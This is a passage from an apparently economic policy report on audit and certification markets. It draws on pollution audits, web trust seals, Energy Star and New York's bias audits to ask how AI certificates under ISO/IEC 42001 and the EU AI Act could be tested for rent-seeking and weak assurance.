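About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. Water pollution fell more than air pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

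The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Factories slightly over the limit had little reason to cut pollution, since an honest report was unlikely to bring a serious penalty. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

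The same project also doubled government inspections at randomly chosen factories, from about two to four a year. According to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to the funder, inspectors cited more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The estimate was a fall of 0.1 standard deviations, so a modest effect is still possible. The researchers think more inspections did little because a penalty was still several steps away.

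Duflo and colleagues introduced the audit reforms as one package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the usual system, which hints that the pay contributed. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else that changed that season could explain the rise.

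The parts probably depend on one another. An auditor can accept a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody back-checks them, and back-checks alone leave auditors competing for repeat business from the factories they inspect. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part could easily see no benefit.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over time, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

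### Templated reports

Software security auditors work mostly with documents, so an invented result may be a paragraph instead of a number. A typical report describes a company's controls, the auditor's tests and the results. Much of the wording can legitimately be the same for every client, since auditors follow the same standard and use the same tests.

Identical findings are more suspicious. Suppose an auditor reports sampling former employees and confirming that the company had closed their accounts. If nobody has left the company, the auditor can't have done that test. A conclusion written before the client supplied any evidence would be just as damning, and file histories can reveal it. A buyer who sees only one report won't notice either problem, but an accreditation body can look for both by comparing a certifier's reports across clients and then checking a few claims against the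 original records.

### Website trust seals

In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from private certifiers to reassure visitors about privacy. The best-known certifier, TRUSTe, charged sites up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked whether certified sites were more trustworthy than uncertified ones.

He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software gave each website's sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs a site offered and scanned them for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, the results were:

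| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4 per cent |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5 per cent |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0 per cent |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5 per cent |

A site with a TRUSTe seal was therefore more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. Signing up at one certified site, Maxmoolah, brought 485 emails a week.

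Dubious sites gain more from looking respectable than famous sites do, so they will be keen to apply if the certifier checks little. The seal need not have made any site worse. TRUSTe relied largely on what sites reported about themselves. According to Edelman, it had revoked two certificates in ten years and had not required any member to make a change in response to the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003.

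TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a site can improve and still be worse than average.

A better objection is that Edelman tested something the seal didn't cover. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy policies and didn't limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could bombard its users and still comply. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Similarly, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that an AI system has a low error rate.

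BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and Edelman presents its seal as having some positive value, but the evidence is thin. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, against about seven predicted by the average rate, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7 per cent of the time. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, Edelman's table shows that BBBOnLine members did worse than others, contrary to his text, though that difference isn't statistically significant either. BBBOnLine's thoroughness also made it slow, and it eventually closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

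### The petrol-powered alarm clock

Investigators can also test a certifier by applying for a certificate that nobody should get. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the government's Energy Star label this way. It set up four fake manufacturers with websites and rented mailboxes, and submitted 20 products that didn't exist.

GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 fake products won the Energy Star label. They included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator and an air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Two of the fake companies that submitted the products later received enquiries from real businesses that wanted to buy them.

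The application forms listed energy figures that met the standard, and nobody checked those figures for most products. An automated system processed the application for the alarm clock, and officials conceded that probably no one had read the clock's description.

Only four of the 20 products needed verification by an outside body. Energy Star rejected two of these, a light bulb and a ventilating fan. GAO had claimed that an institute tested the fan, but officials checked with the institute and learned that it had not. For the third, an air cleaner, GAO left the safety file number blank and said by email that the product met the safety standard. Officials accepted this without contacting the laboratory. The fourth, a string of lights with test results from an invented laboratory, was one of three products still awaiting a decision when the investigation ended.

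The exercise showed that an applicant could get the Energy Star label by lying. It didn't show how many real manufacturers lied, and GAO didn't test Energy Star's checks on products already in shops. GAO's *Energy Star* (2011) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency, which helped run the programme, tested only 244 models in such checks between 2002 and 2009, while the label covered more than 40,000 by 2009.

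The programme had already agreed to tighten its rules when the investigation became public. Since January 2011, a new product has needed approval from a recognised certification body, based on tests in a recognised laboratory. Certification bodies also had to retest a share of models every year, choosing at least half of them at random. They had to take the products from shops or warehouses where possible, and couldn't let the manufacturer pick the sample.

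The reforms left the conflict of interest in place, because manufacturers still paid for these tests and could choose among many laboratories and certifiers. Some manufacturers told GAO that the cost might lead them to certify fewer products. Others complained that they needed the label to sell in many markets but had no independent body to appeal to if they lost it. GAO based its 2011 review on documents and interviews, so the review can't show whether a product like the petrol-powered alarm clock would still have been certified.

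### New York's bias audits

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI. Mayuga (2025), who heads the city agency that enforces the law, told the city council that employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

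The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply with that law while publishing a ratio of 0.5, although other discrimination laws still apply.

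About five months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), they found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not publishing an audit. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have put the report where the students didn't find it. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies also largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only the one that gives the score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight an employer gives the score.

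Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with poor results may not have published them. Publishing a low ratio could lead to a discrimination lawsuit, while the city's fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. These included audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Most audits reported no ratio below 0.8, but many lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which could hide a lower ratio.

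Suppose a tool advances 50 of the 100 men and 45 of the 100 women who stated their sex, so the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. It also advances 25 of the 50 men and 10 of the 50 women who didn't state it. When everyone is included, the women's rate is 0.73 times the men's.

For tools that score candidates, the audits compare how often each group scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5 per cent could have a much larger disparity than the audit reports. Some auditors used "test data" instead of records from actual hiring. Employers often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, and the city keeps no central collection, so anyone who wants to follow a tool over time has to save copies.

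*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) identifies a gap in the rules, which largely leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore report different results for the same tool.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, the city agency had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The city had received two complaints, and only three of 12 test calls reached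 the right office.

We can learn little from so few complaints about how many employers comply, because a rejected applicant seldom knows whether software made the decision, let alone how much weight it had. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Their firm sells bias audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

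### Repeating the checks on AI

Researchers could use each of these methods on AI certificates, but they answer different questions.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | What an AI version would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned auditors and back-checks (Gujarat) | Whether better incentives make auditors more truthful | Which part of the package worked | The tested version, fresh data and a fixed pass mark |
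| Comparison of certified and uncertified products (trust seals) | Whether a certified product is likely to be better | Whether certification caused the difference | The same test for both groups |
| Fake applications (Energy Star) | Whether a bad product can get through | How many real certificates are wrong | A system with known faults, and legal permission to deceive certifiers |
| Search for published audits (New York) | How many firms publish | How many break the law | A public list of the systems the law covers |

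Back-checks are in one respect easier for AI than for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so two honest inspectors can get different readings, but a stored copy of a face matcher should give almost the same scores for the same images every time. If a certifier reports three false alerts and a second laboratory finds 30 with the same images and settings, at least one of them has made a serious mistake or lied.

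For this to work, the certifier would have to keep a sealed copy of the version it tested. The second laboratory would also have to check that customers are using that version, to rule out a substitution like PIP's.

Repeating a test on the same images can't reveal whether the developer trained the model on them. An authority could collect twice as many images as the test requires and withhold a random half from both the developer and the certifier for back-checks.

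When a second laboratory tests a system on new images, its result depends partly on chance. Suppose a certificate states that the system wrongly flags at most 1 person in 10,000, and the laboratory tests 30,000 people. A system exactly at the limit would produce three false alerts on average, but five or more about 18 per cent of the time. Five would therefore be weak evidence against the certifier. Nine or more would justify an investigation, because a system at the limit would produce that many in fewer than 1 in 200 such tests.

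Gujarat also had a legal limit on each pollutant, standard ways to measure pollution and a regulator that punished the worst offenders. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no error limit for an audit to check, so a back-check would often compare one auditor's judgement with another's. The back-check could still show whether the first auditor had examined the records cited in the report.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission assigns the notified body for a few systems, which is one part of the Gujarat package. Gujarat's results don't show whether assignment alone would be enough.

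An undercover test would be cheaper than a randomised experiment. A regulator could alter an ordinary face matcher so that it wrongly flags one group far more often, then submit it to several certifiers through a fake company. If even one certifier approved it, the test would have exposed a weakness, as happened with Energy Star. If 15 randomly chosen certifiers all caught the fault, the result would be less conclusive, because up to about 18 per cent of all certifiers might still miss it, at 95 per cent confidence.

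## The market for AI certificates

Most companies that sell AI certificates started in other kinds of testing or auditing. Testing groups such as BSI, Bureau Veritas and TÜV Austria came from product safety and factory audits, and accounting firms such as PwC came from financial audits. Newer specialists include Apollo Research and CertifAI, a German testing company. People in the industry call their field AI assurance, which covers management-system certificates, product tests, bias audits and compliance software.

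The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the British market has over 524 companies, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, or roughly £1.9 million each. The department thinks the total could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI. That would require average growth of about 30 per cent a year.

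Independent assessors make up a relatively small part of this market, and the department says they face many barriers. Its headline figures don't separate spending on management-system certificates from spending on product tests or advice. Company announcements give a rough idea of the split. Anthropic, IBM, ServiceNow, Facewatch and Corsight have all publicised ISO/IEC 42001 management-system certificates, while product certificates like the one Corsight got from BSI are scarce.

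An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission decided that the standard could not satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system, because it uses a different concept of risk and has a different overall objective. Companies that bought the certificate to prepare for the Act can probably reuse much of the paperwork, but some may have to pay again to show that they comply.

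### Auditors' skills and independence

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. For *Going pro?*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance. The interviewees agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each is needed and who should certify assessors. Some feared that certifying assessors wouldn't make their methods consistent enough to improve the work.

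Fifteen interviews can't show how common incompetent audits are, but the disagreement matters to buyers. A lawyer with a checklist and an engineer with 30,000 test images can both sell an "AI audit", but a shop that wants to know its false alert rate needs the engineer. Groves and colleagues recommend separate qualifications for different specialisms, which would help the shop choose. However, requiring an exam could keep out competent newcomers, especially if established auditors set it.

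The certification industry calls an assessor a "third party" if it is independent of both seller and buyer, even if the seller pays it. Groves and colleagues reserve the term for assessors who have no contract with the company they assess, and call the others second parties. By their definition, nearly every certifier in the AI market is a second party, because the company it assesses hires it.

Assessors also usually see only what the client allows, even at AI laboratories that have invited them in. Demand affects what assessors offer, too. Where regulators don't require assurance, Groves and colleagues advise the industry to explain how its work supports clients' revenue as well as their accountability. This advice is realistic, but a client who buys an audit to increase revenue gains little from a bad result.

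### What compliance costs

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules, gives several cost estimates. Most build on the Commission's original assessment of the Act.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Documentation and information duties, per high-risk system | About €8,000 |
| Entering a high-risk system in the EU database | About €100 |
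| Compliance by all providers of high-risk systems | At most €100–500 million a year |
| Verification for all these providers | About €100 million a year |
| Extra cost if harmonised standards are missing | 34 per cent, or €68–204 million a year |

The 34 per cent comes from a survey of companies that had pledged to prepare early for the Act. Of those that answered the question, 20 per cent expected costs to rise by over 80 per cent without standards, 13 per cent expected a rise of 50 to 80 per cent, 27 per cent expected 20 to 50 per cent, and 40 per cent gave no figure. The average is 34 per cent if that last group is counted as expecting no increase. Without them, the average is about 57 per cent and the extra cost is €113–340 million a year.

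Neither average is very reliable. The survey had 44 respondents, but the reported percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 of them answered this question. Companies that wanted the rules postponed also had a reason to give high figures.

The European Commission estimates that up to 7,425 companies may have high-risk systems to register. Dividing the combined cost of compliance and verification among them gives about €27,000 to €81,000 per company per year. This is only a rough guide, because the cost totals are older than the count of companies. The figure also isn't the fee a notified body charges, which is usually quoted privately.

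The same compliance cost matters much more to a small firm than to a large one. Suppose a company with ten customers and a company with 10,000 each spend €30,000 on compliance. The small company spends €3,000 per customer and the large one €3. If each customer brings in a profit of €2,000 a year, the small company gives up a year and a half of profit and the large one about half a day's.

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) warn in *Making digital regulation work* that technical standards will become a barrier to entry, particularly for start-ups, and point to the significant yearly costs of following them. Kilian has roles on both sides of the market, as chief executive of CertifAI and a board member of the German AI Association.

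This burden is not in itself a rent, because much of the cost of testing is fixed. A face matcher needs the same number of test images whether its developer has ten customers or 10,000.

The Commission proposed simplifying documentation for companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized, which it expected to save them about €2,000 per system. This would not reduce the cost of testing. A public authority could help more by paying once for a large set of secret test images and charging each developer only for running the test.

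### Too few notified bodies

Authorities must designate notified bodies before the providers that need them can buy assessments. Team-NB, the association of European notified bodies for medical devices, warns that designation under the AI Act can begin only after the EU and its member states adopt implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. The high-risk rules will apply to medical devices from August 2028, so if designation takes a year, the notified bodies will have about six months to assess the devices.

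Team-NB complains that legislators made little use of almost two years, and it expects bottlenecks as the deadline approaches. It adds that late standards will make each assessment more complex, so the same number of assessors will get through fewer products.

The timetable is tighter for biometric systems, which must comply from 2 December 2027. A year-long designation process that began in early 2027 would end only just before that date or after it. A company with a new face recognition product might then find nobody to assess it, while competitors could keep selling older models that the Act exempts. The shortage of assessors would protect established developers, even if no certifier profited from it.

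Certifiers could profit too. Suppose 100 companies need an assessment before the deadline, each costs €40,000 to perform, and the notified bodies can complete only 60. If 60 companies would pay €150,000 to meet the deadline, the certifiers can charge that much and collect €6.6 million more than their costs. This extra income is a rent even if nobody planned the shortage.

Rent seeking would require somebody to create the shortage or try to prolong it. Team-NB is asking for faster designation, which would let its members do more work but also increase competition among them. A group protecting a shortage would want slower designation. The request still suits existing notified bodies, which are well placed to be designated first, and speeding up their designation wouldn't necessarily open the market to newcomers.

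High fees in 2028 will therefore be weak evidence that anyone is deliberately restricting entry. They should attract new certifiers, and fees should fall as those certifiers start work. It would be more suspicious if authorities refused competent applicants, or if established certifiers lobbied for admission rules unrelated to competence.

### Who writes the standards

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the European AI standards. Its decisions affect developers, who can comply cheaply with a loose standard, and certifiers (notified bodies), which get more work when a standard is missing.

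The committee's membership list is confidential. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, identified 143 members from LinkedIn profiles and other online sources. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent. Academia and think tanks accounted for 16 per cent, and civil society for 9 per cent. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee.

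In February 2026, however, the European Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. A year earlier, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

Both counts could be roughly right. The campaigners may have missed members who don't advertise their work online, and companies may have been less likely to answer the questionnaire. The share from industry would also have fallen from 55 to 38 per cent if the campaigners had counted the 24 consultants as independent experts. Consultants don't have to disclose their clients publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether it is fairer to count them as industry or as independent.

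A head count is also a poor measure of influence. An unnamed expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had supported the same view in a meeting and turned out to have "the same line manager". A multinational can join the national standards body of each country where it has a branch, and its internal policy may become the first draft of a standard if nobody else has written one. Small companies and charities can rarely afford to participate that much.

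However, an association of small businesses chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU also pays about €4.2 million a year in total to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, for their work on standards of all kinds.

Certification and consulting firms could earn more from standards that are late, complicated or hard to follow without help. Corporate Europe Observatory found that two representatives of the testing company Dekra, and several each from Deloitte and Ernst & Young, were involved in setting standards. These firms also know how audits work in practice, and the evidence doesn't show that any of them delayed or distorted a standard.

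Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, told the campaigners that many participants prefer "best practice" to enforceable requirements. He also said that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. The Commission's checklist for approving standards is stricter and includes reproducible tests, as well as requirements on the product's design and properties instead of the company's competence. Officials who reviewed the drafts in February 2025 found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements.

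### The dispute over secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the EU to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents.

CEN and CENELEC replied that anyone interested can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, after which their members vote. They said they had already gone further than usual for AI, with a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Their rules don't allow working documents to be shared outside the participating organisations.

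The Commission defended this arrangement by arguing that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that sell standards, and that publishing preparatory material would harm their business. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, which exclude people with conflicts of interest, because they would remove AI companies and their technical knowledge from the committee.

This is a good argument against excluding companies but a weak one against naming them, since an expert could declare an employer or a paying client and keep the seat. The commercial argument is stronger for draft texts than for a list of affiliations, because nobody buys the list.

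In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for talks on whether the Commission has the legal means to require more openness (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She was satisfied that the Commission oversees the standards bodies and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She still suggested ways to press those bodies for more transparency, and announced these suggestions on 27 November.

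CEN and CENELEC don't have to follow the suggestions. If they keep their minutes private, researchers will be able to compare a finished standard with companies' published positions, but won't be able to see who proposed or objected to a particular clause.

### Legal protection for certified companies

American lawmakers are also interested in outside assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and ideas from industry. The center sees outside assessors as a way to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more expertise, but cautions that evaluations often don't measure what assessors intend and that experts disagree on which risks matter most.

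A voluntary scheme can attract companies by protecting them in court. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, was an early example. In its original form, the bill would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers, and let certified developers use the certificate as a defence if sued over an injury or property damage.

Supporters can argue that companies currently gain little from an outside assessment, and that legal protection would give them a reason to seek one. Developers would also know in advance what care the law requires. A small developer may value that certainty more than a large one, which can afford years of litigation.

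If a certificate protected companies from liability, they would pay for it whether or not the assessment was any good. Suppose a developer expects to pay $2 million a year in damages, and a certificate would defeat claims worth half that amount. The developer would pay up to $1 million a year for the certificate, even if the assessment cost $50,000 and buyers learned nothing from it. Injured people would receive $1 million a year less in compensation. If several organisations could issue the certificate, developers would have a strong reason to choose the most lenient one.

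Broad protection would also help dishonest companies. Under a complete legal shield, PIP could have used its approvals against its own patients.

Narrower protection would avoid some of these problems. A developer with a certificate for a face matcher's false alert rate at well-lit shop entrances could use it to answer a claim about a false alert in those conditions. The certificate shouldn't help a shop whose staff put an innocent person on the watchlist. A court could treat it as evidence of reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. The protection could end when the developer changes the model or hides a known fault. Making certifiers liable for careless work would give them a reason to refuse weak applicants.

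Such limits suit products with a defined use. For a general-purpose model, the assessor would first have to decide which risks the certificate covered, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's doubts about current evaluations apply most strongly to such models.

### Should outside checks be compulsory?

Wider mandatory certification would bring certifiers more clients, but there is also a public interest case for it. A shop may accept a cheap face matcher that produces many false alerts, because innocent shoppers bear most of the harm. Voluntary certification won't fix this if the shop doesn't ask for a certificate, and developers with poor products can choose not to seek one.

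Campaigners also object to self-assessment. Corporate Europe Observatory describes the AI Act's reliance on it as a victory for industry lobbying.

Critics of compulsory checks reply that assessment before sale suits products that stay the same, but developers keep changing AI systems. Many failures also depend on choices that users make later, such as the length of a watchlist. In *Bias baked in*, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties says of process standards that a company can "tick all the boxes" while its system still does harm.

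The delay can also do harm. Suppose a chain of shops has a million visits a month, and its face matcher raises a false alert on 2 visits in 10,000, or 200 a month. Nine in ten updates would halve that rate, preventing 100 false alerts a month. One in ten would raise it to 20 in 10,000, causing 1,800 extra false alerts a month until staff noticed.

A one-month check delays good updates, which causes an average of 90 extra false alerts per update. If staff would take a month to notice a bad update, catching it first prevents an average of 180 false alerts per update, so the check is worthwhile. A six-month check causes 540 extra false alerts and still prevents only 180. But if staff would take a year to notice the fault, even the six-month check would be worthwhile.

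How much checking an AI system needs before release should depend on how fast assessors work and how quickly users discover mistakes. Monitoring and liability can replace some of these checks where failures are obvious and people can claim compensation. They are poor substitutes where failures stay hidden, as when a hiring tool rejects good candidates who never learn why. The AI Act nevertheless lets providers of hiring tools assess their own products.

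Compulsory checks also need enough assessors and a standard that a product can fail. A law that forced hiring-tool providers to use certifiers without setting such a standard would mainly guarantee the certifiers' income.

### Which signs of a rent are visible

Economic models suggest several signs that certifiers or developers are collecting rents. Outsiders can check only some of them in today's AI market.

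| Sign | What outsiders can examine now | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Few applicants fail | Certificates that companies announce | Numbers of applications, refusals and withdrawals |
| Certified systems perform no better | Face recognition developers' error rates in NIST's tests | Tests of the versions and settings that customers use |
| Fees far exceed costs | Quotes from individual certifiers | Hours worked and costs for each type of certificate |
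| Barriers keep competent certifiers out | The rules for accreditation and designation | Refused applications, with reasons, and waiting times |
| Companies influence the rules for profit | Some committee members' employers | Minutes, proposed wording and consultants' clients |
| Buyers learn nothing from a compulsory certificate | Nothing for the AI Act's high-risk rules, which don't yet apply | Tests of assessed and exempt products after December 2027 |

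A researcher could start on the second row now by matching NIST's results with the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that companies advertise. If certified developers missed as many genuine matches as the others at the same false match rate, a buyer would have no reason to treat the certificate as a sign of accuracy. If they did better, the certificate might still not be the cause, since a well-funded developer can afford both a better model and an audit. Comparing each developer's progress before and after certification would help separate the effect of certification from that of funding.

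Certification fees are hard to compare. A researcher posing as a client could collect quotes for the same imaginary company, but a high quote might reflect a careful audit and a low one a copied report. To compare them, the researcher would need each quote to include how many days the auditors would spend and what they would examine.

Until at least 2028, a shortage of notified bodies will make it harder to tell whether high fees are a sign of rent seeking. If fees for biometric assessments start high and fall as authorities designate more bodies, the early prices probably reflected the rush for assessments. If fees stay high for years while qualified applicants wait for designation, regulators should ask who benefits from the delay.
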